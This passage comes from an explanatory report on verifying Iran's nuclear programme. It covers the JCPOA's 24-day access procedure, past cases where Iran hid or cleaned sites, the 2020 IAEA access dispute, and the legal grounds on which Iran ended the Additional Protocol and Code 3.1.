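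The main disagreement was about the small centrifuge plant. Centrifuges that have run with uranium are contaminated, so by the supporters' reasoning even a small plant should leave particles behind. Albright assumed a plant that Iran had designed from the start to contain leaks and to be dismantled quickly. He acknowledged that Iran had never had to clean a site in 24 days, but argued that its earlier clean-ups were slow partly because it hadn't expected to be caught. Heinonen also expected Iran to have plans ready next time. No public case has tested whether such a design would work.

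How much a plant like this would matter depends on how enriched its starting uranium is. Albright assumed that an IR-2m, one of Iran's better centrifuges, does about four separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, so 300 of them would do 1,200. Turning natural uranium into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. The plant would need about four years to do that, which would give intelligence services a long time to find it. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60%, it would need fewer than 100 units, which would take about a month. Iran had no 60% uranium in 2015 but hundreds of kilograms by 2025. The 24-day limit was therefore much less risky while Iran kept to the deal's other limits.

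The deal also banned Iran from weapons research, including simulating nuclear explosions on computers and developing the multi-point detonation systems that set off a bomb's explosives. Moniz presented these bans as a strength because they had no expiry date. Heinonen called them extremely difficult to verify because the work involves no nuclear material and has no easily spotted signature. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought Iran would most likely use any secret site for such research, because it had already mastered enrichment and had more to learn about bomb design. *Inspections and Monitoring* acknowledged that the 24-day procedure might miss this work, but argued that a country cannot build a bomb without producing the nuclear material, which is much harder to hide.

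### Four attempts at concealment

In four well-known cases, Iran cleaned or emptied a site before inspectors took samples. The interval was months or years each time, so none of these cases is a direct test of 24 days.

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran where Iran secretly developed centrifuges and enriched small amounts of uranium. The IAEA asked for access in February 2003. Iran drew out the negotiations for six months and spent weeks of that time removing equipment and renovating the building. The samples inspectors took afterward still contained enriched uranium, which Albright attributed to a ventilation duct that Iran had forgotten to replace.

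Both sides cited this case. Moniz took it to show that a determined clean-up had failed even with a six-month delay. But Heinonen told The New York Times that the renovated parts of the building had shown no trace of enrichment, and that the contamination came from parts that Iran had left alone. So the renovation, which took weeks, worked where Iran did it. An improvised clean-up in 24 days would probably miss something too, but a crew that had rehearsed the job and knew about the ducts might not.

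Iran removed the whole site at Lavisan-Shian, a military research centre in Tehran. Albright says Iran decided in late 2003 to eliminate it, probably because it feared a visit from the IAEA. Over the following months, crews demolished the buildings, scraped away the soil and carted off the rubble. By the time inspectors arrived in 2004, the site had a garden and a playground. The inspectors found no sign of nuclear material, and Iran refused to let them sample the rubble.

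The clean result left open whether the site had ever held uranium, but later evidence suggested that it had. In 2018 Israel stole Iranian documents about the old weapons programme and shared them with the IAEA. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2021), the agency was by then asking Iran about a missing disc of uranium metal. The disc was allegedly related to work at Lavisan-Shian on a neutron initiator, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction. In May 2022 the IAEA concluded that Iran should have declared the uranium metal activities there, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

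So a state can defeat sampling if it is willing to remove the ground as well. But removing it took Iran months and was conspicuous. Iran also began before the IAEA had asked to visit, so a shorter access deadline would not have saved the evidence, though an earlier request could have.

Parchin is a large military complex where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon inside a steel chamber. The agency asked for access in 2012, but Iran refused during two visits by IAEA teams. Iranian officials said the evidence rested on "forged documents", according to Fox News' *Inspection policy lined out in Iran deal raising questions*. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran rebuilding and cleaning the site. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, visited on 20 September 2015, and the IAEA confirmed it had samples for analysis.

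How these samples were collected was controversial. Albright doubted that a reported plan for Iran to take its own swabs was sound, because IAEA staff normally take them. The Arms Control Association replied that Iranians could take swabs in front of inspectors, using IAEA materials, and that former IAEA officials considered this an established procedure.

The laboratories found man-made particles of uranium. Iran had claimed that it used the main building to store chemicals for making explosives, but neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this. The IAEA reached no definite conclusion about what had happened there, and reported that Iran's building work had impeded its investigation. Parchin therefore supports the claim that uranium can survive a long clean-up, but it also shows that a few particles may not be enough to establish what happened at a site. Two weeks after the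 IAEA published these findings, its Board closed the wider inquiry into Iran's past weapons work, a step that the nuclear deal required before it could take effect.

The last case, Turquzabad, was a warehouse on the edge of Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, identified it in a speech at the UN in September 2018 and claimed that Iran had been emptying it. The IAEA detected uranium particles there about five months later, in February 2019. It isn't clear how much of the delay was due to Iranian resistance and how much to the agency's caution.

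The warehouse was apparently used for storage, so even keeping contaminated items in a building can leave enough particles for a swab to pick up. Inspectors could not tell from the particles where the items had gone. The Institute for Science and International Security noted in February 2021 that Iran had gone 18 months without giving a credible explanation, and the Arms Control Association still listed the question as open in February 2025. Inspectors also found uranium at two other sites that Iran had kept them out of for months in 2020.

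Sampling found uranium at three of the four sites, but this is not a reliable success rate, because the public hears about concealment mostly when it fails or when a satellite photographs it. If Iran cleared out a small workshop that inspectors never heard of, the case would not be counted. Iran also did not face a 24-day limit in any of the four cases, so it had no reason to prepare for one.

### Lasting and perishable evidence

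In these cases, whether evidence survived depended more on the kind of evidence than on the length of the delay. Uranium particles lasted through six months of obstruction at Kalaye and more than three years at Parchin. A 24-day delay does little to help a state remove such particles, provided that inspectors can sample freely and the state doesn't demolish the whole site. Supporters of the deal were right about this, and most critics agreed.

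Equipment and material are less durable as evidence, because a state can move them. At Turquzabad, the particles suggested that something had been there, but inspectors could have learned from the containers themselves how much uranium Iran had and what it was for. An inspection within a day might have found the containers. Even where a violation leaves permanent traces, a delay can leave inspectors knowing only that Iran once had something at a site, not what it has now.

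Delay hinders inspectors most when the violation leaves no material trace. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run computer models of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009, even though Iran had refused to discuss its modelling. Swabs could not have detected the modelling, and the agency had to rely on incomplete and fragmentary calculations. If inspectors had instead hoped to find the modelling files on a computer at a suspected site, even a 24-hour delay would have been too long, let alone 24 days, because someone can copy and delete a file in minutes.

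## Was the 24-day procedure ever used?

The procedure was probably never used. There is no public sign that the IAEA ever made a request under paragraphs 74 to 78. Its clearest occasion to do so came in January 2020, when Iran refused to let inspectors into two undeclared sites. The agency had requested access under the Additional Protocol, which has no deadline for settling a dispute, and it kept to the protocol after Iran refused. Inspectors reached the first site about seven months after the request and the second after about eight.

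### How much the public record can settle

The deal's first years are the hardest to check. In February 2017, a year after the extra inspections began, Iran Watch wrote that it was "unclear whether a single challenge inspection has been sought or mounted". Before the deal, IAEA reports had given the sites inspectors visited, the dates, and the questions inspectors asked. Afterwards, the reports said only that inspectors had used complementary access at "sites and other locations in Iran". If the IAEA had invoked section Q and Iran had quietly agreed to a visit within the first 14 days, outsiders would probably not know.

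A dispute that reached the Joint Commission would have been harder to hide, even though the Commission's work was confidential. All eight participants would have known about it, and other Commission secrets had already come out. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security revealed that the Commission had exempted Iran from some of the deal's nuclear limits. From January 2017 to May 2018, the US, one of the eight participants, also had an administration that was looking for reasons to leave the deal, and an Iranian refusal would have been a strong one. But when President Trump attacked the deal in October 2017, he accused Iran of intimidating inspectors into not using their full powers, which is a complaint about requests the agency had not made rather than requests Iran had refused.

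So a contested request before 2018 is very unlikely. An uncontested one is possible, but the agency had little reason to make one while the protocol was working. Iran granted 33 complementary accesses in 2019, according to a statement to the Board by Iran's Permanent Mission (2020).

### The 2017 dispute over military sites

Iranian leaders had ruled out visits to military sites from the start. In July 2015 Ali Akbar Velayati, the Supreme Leader's foreign policy adviser, told Al Jazeera that such visits were "forbidden", and Foreign Minister Javad Zarif assured parliament that they were a "red line". Iran Watch urged the IAEA to test this position as soon as possible.

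In August 2017, Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, went to Vienna to press the agency about military sites, and Iranian officials repeated that inspectors would not enter them. Amano, then the agency's head, answered that the agency did not distinguish between civilian and military locations when deciding where to go. Agency officials told reporters that they would not visit a military site just to send a political signal.

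Iran claimed an exemption that the deal did not contain, but the IAEA had not tested its own claimed right of access against a refusal. Section Q was also poorly suited to a test case, because the agency could not make a proper request without evidence about a particular site.

### Two refusals in January 2020

The evidence came from the Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018. The IAEA checked these documents and other information, and in 2019 it began asking about several places. The first was the Turquzabad warehouse, which Iran let inspectors enter that February under the Additional Protocol.

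The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report to its Board dated 3 March 2020, describes three letters the agency sent Iran in July and August 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear material at three more locations. (The agency used the same title for its later reports on the case.) Each letter included detailed supporting information. Iran answered none of them. The agency sent three reminders, handing over the last on 17 January 2020.

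The agency did not name the locations publicly until 2022. One was Lavisan-Shian. Iran had razed it so thoroughly that inspectors saw no point in going back, as the IAEA's report of June 2020 explains, and they planned instead to look for the missing uranium disc at a declared laboratory. They did want to visit the other two:

- Varamin, where Iran may have processed uranium ore and converted it into other compounds in 2003. Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004.
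- "Marivan", near the town of Abadeh, where Iran may have tested conventional explosives outdoors in 2003 in preparation for using neutron detectors. Iran began demolishing buildings in one part of the site in July 2019, immediately after the agency told it what the Turquzabad samples had shown.

On 26 and 27 January 2020 the IAEA notified Iran that it wanted to take samples at the two sites on 28 and 30 January. Iran replied verbally on 27 January that it was "unable" to provide access to either. To explain its refusal, Iran sent a letter the next day citing paragraph 14 of the JCPOA and the Board's December 2015 resolution, which had closed the inquiry into its past weapons work. It wrote that it would "not recognize any allegation on past activities".

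Under the Additional Protocol, a state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency without delay, at a neighbouring location or by other means. The agency pointed this out on 31 January and noted that Iran had offered no alternative. But the protocol does not define "without delay" in days, and the two sides spent the spring in talks. On 2 June Iran wrote that it was willing to satisfy the requests but that "legal ambiguities" remained, and that its position on "such non-urgent issue" should not count as a denial. The agency replied two days later that there were no ambiguities and that Iran had denied access for over four months.

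Iran also thought it was being singled out. Its Permanent Mission told the Board that the country received more than 20% of all the agency's inspections and was applying the protocol voluntarily. Both points were relevant to Iran's general cooperation but did not answer the questions about these two sites.

On 19 June the Board called on Iran to provide "prompt access", with Russia and China the only members to vote against. Grossi then went to Tehran and issued a joint statement with Iran on 26 August, under which Iran would "voluntarily" open both sites on dates already agreed. In the statement, which the IAEA (2020) circulated to its members, the agency also declared that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions for Iran and no further requests to visit places Iran had not declared. This was probably part of what the agency conceded to gain access. The agency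 did not rule out new requests if it received new information.

### The day count

The agency has not published the exact day of either visit. Both followed the joint statement, and the IAEA's November 2024 report dates the Varamin samples to August 2020, so that visit took place between 26 and 31 August. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog inspects second site Iran had previously barred access to* quotes an agency statement that the second visit took place "this week", and Iran Watch (2020) lists an Al Jazeera story on that inspection under 30 September. The table counts from 26 January, the date of the earlier notice.

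| | Varamin | Marivan |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's first questions | August 2019 | August 2019 |
| Date the IAEA asked to enter | 28 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 |
| Inspectors entered | 26–31 August 2020 | 27–30 September 2020 |
| Days from request to entry | 213–218 | 245–248 |
| Days allowed from a section Q request | 24 | 24 |

The sources disagree slightly about the dates. The Times of Israel put the first visit in early September, which would add a few days. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the Marivan visit to August, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's statements that it visited one site in August and the other in September.

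Whichever of these dates is used, the delay was roughly nine or ten times the 24 days. If the agency had started the 24-day period under section Q on 26 January, access would have been due on 19 February. If Iran had refused, the remaining steps, up to the return of UN sanctions, would have ended on 24 April, four months before inspectors entered Varamin. But section Q might still not have got them in by February, because the Western participants no longer had five votes on the Joint Commission and Iran could have refused whatever the Commission advised.

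Despite the wait, samples from both sites contained man-made uranium particles, even at Varamin, where Iran had knocked down most of the buildings 16 years earlier. But inspectors lost other evidence at Marivan. They could not get into the explosives site's control bunker, according to Albright and colleagues, and Iran later demolished it. Heinonen had warned Congress in 2015 about this kind of partial access, and a deadline for entering a site would not have prevented it.

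### Why the IAEA stayed with the protocol

In a letter of 31 January 2020, the IAEA told Iran that it was relying only on the safeguards agreement and the protocol, and that the visits had nothing to do with checking the JCPOA, according to the agency's report to the Board. The letter shows which rules the agency was using, but not why it did not use section Q once Iran had refused. The explanations for that are largely inference.

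The legal explanation is the most convincing. Section Q was voluntary, and only a breach of the binding safeguards agreement could lead the Board to find Iran in non-compliance. The agency had based its questions on Article 69 of that agreement as well as on the protocol. When Iran stopped applying the protocol and the JCPOA's extra measures in February 2021, it therefore still had to answer questions about undeclared material, as the Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that month. An investigation based only on section Q would have had no legal basis left. Relying on the safeguards agreement helped less with the visits themselves, because the right to enter at short notice came from the protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally.

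The age of the suspected work was another reason to use the protocol. The agency's questions were mainly about activities in 2003 or earlier, and Iran refused because it considered the past closed. The agency answered that a state must account for its nuclear material however old the matter is. The Arms Control Association likewise describes the investigation as accounting for material, separate from the earlier weapons inquiry. Under section Q, Iran could also have objected that a 2003 experiment had nothing to do with verifying a 2015 deal. This objection would not have been decisive, because section Q covered undeclared nuclear material without any cut-off date and some of the suspicious activity was recent, including the demolition at Marivan.

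The loss of the US vote on the Joint Commission in May 2018 can't explain why the agency first chose the protocol, because the agency was already using it by then. It could explain why the agency didn't turn to section Q after the refusal, though the Carnegie Endowment had expected it to do so in such a case. Russia and China opposed even the Board's call for access, so neither was likely to supply a fifth vote on the Commission, but they had no veto at the Board. No public document shows that the agency reasoned this way.

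The wish to preserve the deal is also an inference, though the timing supports it. A refusal under section Q would have been a dispute under the JCPOA, one step from snapback. Eight days after Iran turned the inspectors away, the participants indefinitely extended the dispute process that the E3 had begun over Iran's other breaches. The E3 were putting off one confrontation and were unlikely to want a second. But it was up to the IAEA to invoke section Q, and there is no public evidence that anyone asked Grossi not to.

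Ordinary practice and the firmer legal basis are together enough to explain the January 2020 requests. The lost majority and the deal's fragility better explain why no section Q request followed.

### From the samples to a finding of non-compliance

After gaining access, the agency gave Iran the results in January 2021 and asked where the uranium had come from. According to the IAEA's report of 23 February, Iran had still not answered.

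Iran eventually offered explanations under a new joint statement in March 2022, but the IAEA's May 2022 report rejected most of them. Iran claimed that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, which matched neither the satellite images nor the samples. It suggested that a third party had contaminated both sites to sabotage them, but gave no evidence. It also said that unknown people had looted the bunkers at Marivan after the inspectors' visit, and that Iran had then demolished them.

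Two of the four cases ended without a full answer. The agency never found the disc from Lavisan-Shian, but it could not rule out that Iran had melted it down into its declared stock, and it stopped asking in January 2022. In 2023 it accepted as possible Iran's explanation that the particles at Marivan came from a mine and laboratory run by another country, but it did not withdraw its assessment that Iran had carried out undeclared explosive tests there.

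The IAEA's questions about Varamin and Turquzabad remained unresolved. By November 2024 the agency had concluded that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003, and that containers from it had ended up at Turquzabad. Iran had moved some containers out of the Turquzabad warehouse intact in 2018, and the agency did not know where they had gone. Iran maintained that it had dismantled all of the containers on site.

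The Board passed five resolutions, in June 2020, June and November 2022, and June and November 2024. The first four urged Iran to cooperate without formally finding it in breach, and the fifth led to a comprehensive report, which Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these sites had been part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues highlighted the report's further finding that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

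On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters story on MyJoyOnline. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The IAEA's resolution (2025) still asked Iran for the location of the missing material and equipment, more than five years after the agency had first asked to enter Varamin. The Board put off deciding when to report to the Security Council.

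## Why could Iran end the Additional Protocol by letter?

Iran could end the protocol by letter because it had never ratified it. It was applying the protocol provisionally, and treaty law lets a state stop doing that by giving notice. On 15 February 2021, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. The letter, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reproduces, listed eight items, which were the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and six measures that existed only in the JCPOA. One of those six was "access pursuant to provisions of the JCPOA", so the same letter ended the 24-day procedure.

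Grossi answered the next day. He was worried about the effect of all the cuts, but Code 3.1 was the only item he is reported to have called a legal obligation.

### What Iran promised in 2015

Paragraph 64 of Annex I, in the text the UN Security Council endorsed, asked Iran first to notify the IAEA that it was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally under the protocol's Article 17(b), and later to "seek ratification and entry into force". Article 17(b) allows a state to declare that it is applying the protocol provisionally, but has no rule about how the state may stop.

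Iran had to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol on Transition Day. That day was set for eight years after the deal's Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The Permanent Mission of Iran dates Adoption Day to 18 October 2015, so Transition Day would have been 18 October 2023. Iran stopped applying the protocol almost two years and eight months before that date.

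Even on Transition Day, the deal required Iran only to try to ratify the protocol, subject to the constitutional roles of its president and parliament. If the government had submitted the protocol and parliament had voted it down, Iran could have argued that it had kept its promise.

The United States had a similar arrangement. Until Transition Day it only had to stop applying the sanctions the deal covered, and on that day the administration was to seek legislation ending some of them. For eight years, each side could therefore reverse its main concession without asking its legislature. President Trump did so with an announcement in May 2018, and Iran with a letter in February 2021.

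### What treaty law allows

Under Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can end its provisional application of a treaty by notifying the other states involved that it does not intend to join, unless the states have agreed otherwise. The convention covers only treaties between states, and Iran's protocol is with an organisation. A 1986 convention has a nearly identical article for treaties with organisations, but it has not entered into force. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, covers both kinds of treaty. It isn't binding, but it is the fullest official account of the rules.

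According to the guide, provisional application creates a binding obligation for as long as it lasts, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A state that breaks the obligation is responsible for the breach and cannot use its own laws as an excuse. On this reading, Iran's treaty duties under the protocol were binding from January 2016 to February 2021, although Iran could reply that the JCPOA's heading of "voluntary measures" meant the parties had agreed otherwise.

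Ending the obligation is much easier. Iran's letter did not quite fit Article 25, because Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol, not that it would never join. But under the guide, a state may also end provisional application on other grounds, even if it still intends to join the treaty later, as long as it notifies the others and specifies the grounds.

The guide also sets no general notice period. For treaties already in force that have no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires 12 months' notice where withdrawal is possible. The Commission decided against a similar rule for provisional application because Article 25 is meant to be flexible and there was too little state practice. It did note in its commentary that ending some treaties, such as those that set up institutions, "warrants sufficient advance notice". An inspection system with equipment in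 place arguably belongs in this group, and Iran's eight days' notice was short. But the commentary gives no number of days, so it would be hard to call the notice unlawful.

Iran's signing of the protocol in December 2003 might also have restricted what it could do. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. Rydberg (2024) examines how this duty interacts with the ending of provisional application. The duty probably did not oblige Iran to keep admitting inspectors. If it had, signing the protocol would have had much the same effect as ratifying it, and the right to end provisional application would have been worthless.

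Iran was still answerable for the period before it stopped applying the Protocol. Under the guide's default rule, ending provisional application leaves existing rights and legal situations intact. The IAEA could therefore keep using the samples it had collected at Varamin and Marivan in 2020.

### The precedent of 2003 to 2006

Iran had stopped applying the protocol once before. It had begun following the protocol in late 2003, hoping to avoid being referred to the Security Council. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but the Board did not do so until 2006 (Ford 2012). After the Board reported Iran that February, Iran stopped applying the protocol within the month, since cooperation could no longer prevent a referral.

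Stopping the Additional Protocol was lawful in both 2006 and 2021 because Iran had not ratified it. Iran's leaders wavered over ratification in the early 2000s but never completed it.

The negotiators of 2015 knew this history and improved on the earlier arrangement by requiring a formal notification and setting a date for Iran to seek ratification. But they left Iran free to stop applying the protocol before that date. Both times Iran stopped, it did so over a decision by other governments that it wanted to prevent or reverse.

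### Why Code 3.1 is different

Modified Code 3.1, the rule on reporting new plants early, is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules for carrying out Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it was "suspending" the rule. In the JCPOA, Iran promised to implement it in full for as long as the safeguards agreement remained in force.

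The IAEA said in both 2007 and 2021 that Article 39 of the safeguards agreement does not let one side change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending them.

Iran has argued that modified Code 3.1 did not bind it because parliament had never ratified it. South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* reports that in 2011 an Iranian official also called the code "merely a suggestion". The ratification argument is weak because Iran and the IAEA can change the Subsidiary Arrangements by simple agreement, as they did in 2003. The change didn't need ratification, so Iran was never applying it provisionally.

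Mercille (2009), who thought Iran had a legal case, pointed out that the safeguards agreement forbids one-sided "modification" but does not mention withdrawal. The distinction is thin, because withdrawing from the modified code returned Iran to the old 180-day rule, which changed the arrangements just as a modification would have.

The consequences of a violation are less clear. The Board considered the question in March 2009, and the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) set out the legal issues. Mercille quotes the adviser, Johan Rautenbach, as saying that Iran's return to the old rule was inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements, but that it was "difficult to conclude" that this alone breached the safeguards agreement.

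Later that year the disclosure of Fordow, near the city of Qom, made the issue more pressing. James Acton argued in a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2009) that Iran had broken its obligations even if it had decided to build the plant after March 2007, because it had no right to suspend the code. Dan Joyner, a law professor, replied that Subsidiary Arrangements might have no legal force of their own. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises the dispute. The IAEA has the stronger argument on whether Iran could suspend the code, but its own lawyer had hesitated to call the suspension a breach of the treaty, which made the suspension harder to punish.

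| | Additional Protocol | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How Iran accepted it | Signed in 2003, never ratified | Agreed with the IAEA in February 2003 |
| Ratification needed to bind Iran | Yes | No, according to the IAEA |
| First withdrawal | February 2006 | March 2007 |
| Promise in the JCPOA | Provisional application, then an attempt to ratify | Full implementation while the safeguards agreement lasts |
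| Second withdrawal | February 2021 | February 2021 |
| IAEA's legal objection in 2021 | None reported | Iran cannot suspend it |

### Iran's justification and the E3's answer

Iran gave its reasons in an explanatory note of 29 January 2021, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The note describes the JCPOA as an exchange that the United States had destroyed. It says that after leaving, the US restored its sanctions and added new ones, and that by Iran's count 1,553 people and organisations were now under sanctions. According to the note, Iran had shown "strategic patience" for a year, during which the IAEA repeatedly confirmed its compliance. The Europeans had issued supportive statements but found no working way to offset the US sanctions.

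On this basis Iran claimed rights under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Paragraph 26 contains Iran's statement about restored sanctions, which Rouhani had already invoked in 2019. Paragraph 36 lets a participant stop performing its commitments if the dispute process fails to resolve a serious complaint. Iran added that it would reverse its steps if the other participants met their commitments and lifted the sanctions. It also gave an assurance that all its steps so far had taken place under IAEA monitoring, but it cut that monitoring back 25 days later.

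When the E3 began their own dispute in January 2020, they said Iran had never triggered the dispute process and so had no legal grounds to stop implementing the deal. Iran maintained that it had used the process after the US withdrawal.

The E3's objection answers Iran's use of paragraph 36 well, because that paragraph lets a party stop only after going through the process. It is less convincing for paragraph 26, where Iran's statement has no such condition. But paragraph 26 records only what Iran "has stated", and the other parties never wrote that they agreed. The text doesn't fully support either side, which may be why all the negotiators could accept it.

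More basically, both paragraphs concern "commitments under this JCPOA". They could excuse Iran from measures that existed only in the deal, such as the monitoring of centrifuge parts, but not from Code 3.1, which Iran owed to the IAEA under an older agreement. The Additional Protocol is also an agreement with the IAEA, which had imposed no sanctions, so Iran's right to stop applying it came from the rules on provisional application. The US exit gave Iran a political reason to use that right.

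### The law of December 2020

The Iranian government also told foreign officials that it had no choice. A new law, the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests, required it to curb inspections. Parliament passed the bill on 1 December 2020, with 251 of the 260 members present in favour, and approved a revision the next day.

Parliament had been working on the law since June and had approved a draft in early November, according to Rome (2023), in *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*. Rome thinks the law was more likely meant to push whoever won the US election into rejoining the deal quickly than to respond to the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, and that the killing sped up its approval. Fakhrizadeh was killed about a week before the law passed, and Iran blamed Israel. Many people took the law as a response, and Iran's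 explanatory note also mentions the killing.

Most of the law was about expanding the nuclear programme. It required, for example, at least 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20% each year. Inspections come up in Article 6, which NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives in English. The article told the government to stop all inspections beyond the safeguards agreement after two months unless three conditions were met:

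- The other signatories, including the E3, China and Russia, had fully delivered on their commitments.
- Iran's banking relations were back to normal.
- Iran could export oil freely and bring the proceeds home at once.

The law took effect on 25 December, and Iran stopped the inspections 60 days later, which is exactly two months in the Iranian calendar. The conditions were nearly impossible to meet in that time. US sanctions were the main obstacle to Iran's banking and oil sales. The five countries named in the article could not have lifted them, and President Biden took office only 34 days before the deadline.

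The law also did not require inspections to resume even if the other parties removed all sanctions, including those over human rights and Iran's military programmes. In that case, the government had to report the removal to parliament, and two committees would assess the report.

President Rouhani opposed the law, arguing that parliament had no authority over the matter and that the law would obstruct efforts to revive the deal. The Supreme National Security Council, which includes the president, military leaders and representatives of the Supreme Leader, normally makes Iran's nuclear decisions. But the Guardian Council, an unelected body that vets legislation, approved the bill on 2 December. Three days later the Supreme National Security Council endorsed it and told the factions to end their "fruitless quarrels", as CGTN (2020) reported. Article 8 made the president and his officials responsible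 for carrying out the law, and Article 9 set criminal penalties for refusing. Zarif, the foreign minister, said the government did not like the law but had "no other option".

In practice the government had more discretion than the law suggests. In February 2021 it reached a technical understanding with the IAEA that let some monitoring equipment keep recording for up to three months. The government argued that this complied with Article 6 because inspectors would not see the recordings unless Iran and the other powers reached a deal. Many members of parliament disagreed. In May 2023 the next government let the IAEA reinstall cameras at centrifuge workshops despite similar complaints. Rome concludes that the law was not the main driver of Iran's nuclear decisions, noting that Iran also went well beyond the law's requirements, for instance by enriching uranium to 60%.

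Under the International Law Commission's guide, a domestic law would not have excused Iran if it had been breaking a treaty obligation. The law still helped Iran in negotiations. Four days before Iran's letter, Grossi had offered to look for a solution compatible with Iranian law, so the IAEA was bargaining within limits that Iran's parliament had set.

### Why stopping was so easy

The deal's wording helped Iran, because the main text lists both the protocol and Code 3.1 under the heading "voluntary measures". Iran's letter used the same word for everything it was ending. In March 2021 Iran's ambassador in Vienna still described the protocol as something Iran had accepted voluntarily, according to IRNA's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). That was a fair description of the protocol, but Code 3.1 was a standing obligation,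 and the heading let Iran present it as voluntary too.

The negotiators could also have required notice before Iran stopped applying the protocol. The default rules apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, and some treaties specify when the end of provisional application takes effect. Even leaving the NPT requires three months' notice. The JCPOA set no notice period for the protocol, so the IAEA had eight days to negotiate a substitute.

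The deal also set no penalty for withdrawing monitoring. The other participants could respond by restoring UN sanctions, a step known as snapback, but they had had grounds to do so since Iran began exceeding the nuclear limits in 2019, and the E3 had put their own dispute on hold. Ending the protocol gave them another reason to use a penalty they were already choosing not to use. US sanctions had already returned, so Iran had little relief left to lose.

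If Iran had ratified the Additional Protocol, stopping it would have breached a treaty in force, and the IAEA's Board could have reported the breach to the Security Council. But ratification might not have kept the inspectors' access. Iran dropped Code 3.1 on the same day as the protocol, even though the IAEA had been telling Iran since 2007 that it had no right to drop the code.

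## What did Iran switch off from 2021, and what did inspectors lose?

After 23 February 2021 inspectors could still follow most of Iran's enriched uranium, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was building or keep track of its uranium ore concentrate and heavy water. For the next 15 months the IAEA's cameras and meters mostly kept recording these activities under a temporary deal, but Iran held the recordings and the agency could not look at them. In June 2022 the agency removed the equipment at Iran's request. By then it had permanently lost some of the data.

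### What the eight measures had shown

Iran's letter of 15 February listed the measures under eight short headings and offered to clarify them if the IAEA asked. The IAEA's report of 23 February, the last to draw on all eight, indicates how much inspectors had learned from them. Inspectors knew, for example, that Iran had 131.4 tonnes of heavy water, and that in the latest reporting period it had made 7.0 tonnes, exported 5.4, used 2.2 for research and recovered 4.0 from contaminated water. They also knew that Iran had taken 97 centrifuges out of storage to replace broken ones at Natanz.

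The table compares that report with the one the IAEA issued on 31 May 2021, three months into the halt.

| Measure in Iran's letter | What it had shown inspectors | Position in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Iran's wider nuclear activities, through declarations and short-notice visits | No updated declarations, no visits |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Plans for new plants, from the decision to build | Iran said it planned no new plant in the near future |
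| Modern technologies and long-term presence | Enrichment levels, and whether seals were intact | Devices in place but data withheld; long-term visas continued |
| Uranium ore concentrate | How much Iran made or bought, and that all of it went to the conversion plant | No information |
| Enrichment | Activity at Natanz and Fordow, through daily visits on request; the number of centrifuges in storage | Regular visits but not daily ones; storage footage withheld |
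| Access under the JCPOA | Nothing publicly known, since the 24-day procedure was probably never used | Ended |
| Monitoring of the voluntary measures | Whether Iran was keeping its other commitments, including the ban on weapons research | The agency could not verify them |
| Centrifuge component manufacturing | How many rotor tubes and bellows Iran made, and what it used them for | No declarations; footage withheld |

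The monitoring had shown that Iran was using its declared machines to make parts for cascades that the deal did not allow. On 15 February, the day of Iran's letter, inspectors confirmed that Iran was still making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the agency had not kept under surveillance. Three months later, the agency could not say how extensive this production had been.

The online enrichment monitors mainly saved time. Without the monitors, inspectors had to take samples and send them to a laboratory, which takes much longer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Explainer-IAEA's monitoring deal with Iran that expires on June 24*.

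Losing Code 3.1 mattered more over time. In 2021 Iran offered to look for a solution with the IAEA and said no new plants were coming. But by late 2023 it had announced sites for new power reactors and a research reactor, and an official had said excavation for one of them was about to start. The IAEA asked for preliminary designs and reported that by November 2024 it had received none. Among countries with significant nuclear activities and a safeguards agreement like Iran's, only Iran did not apply the modified code.

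### What continued under the safeguards agreement

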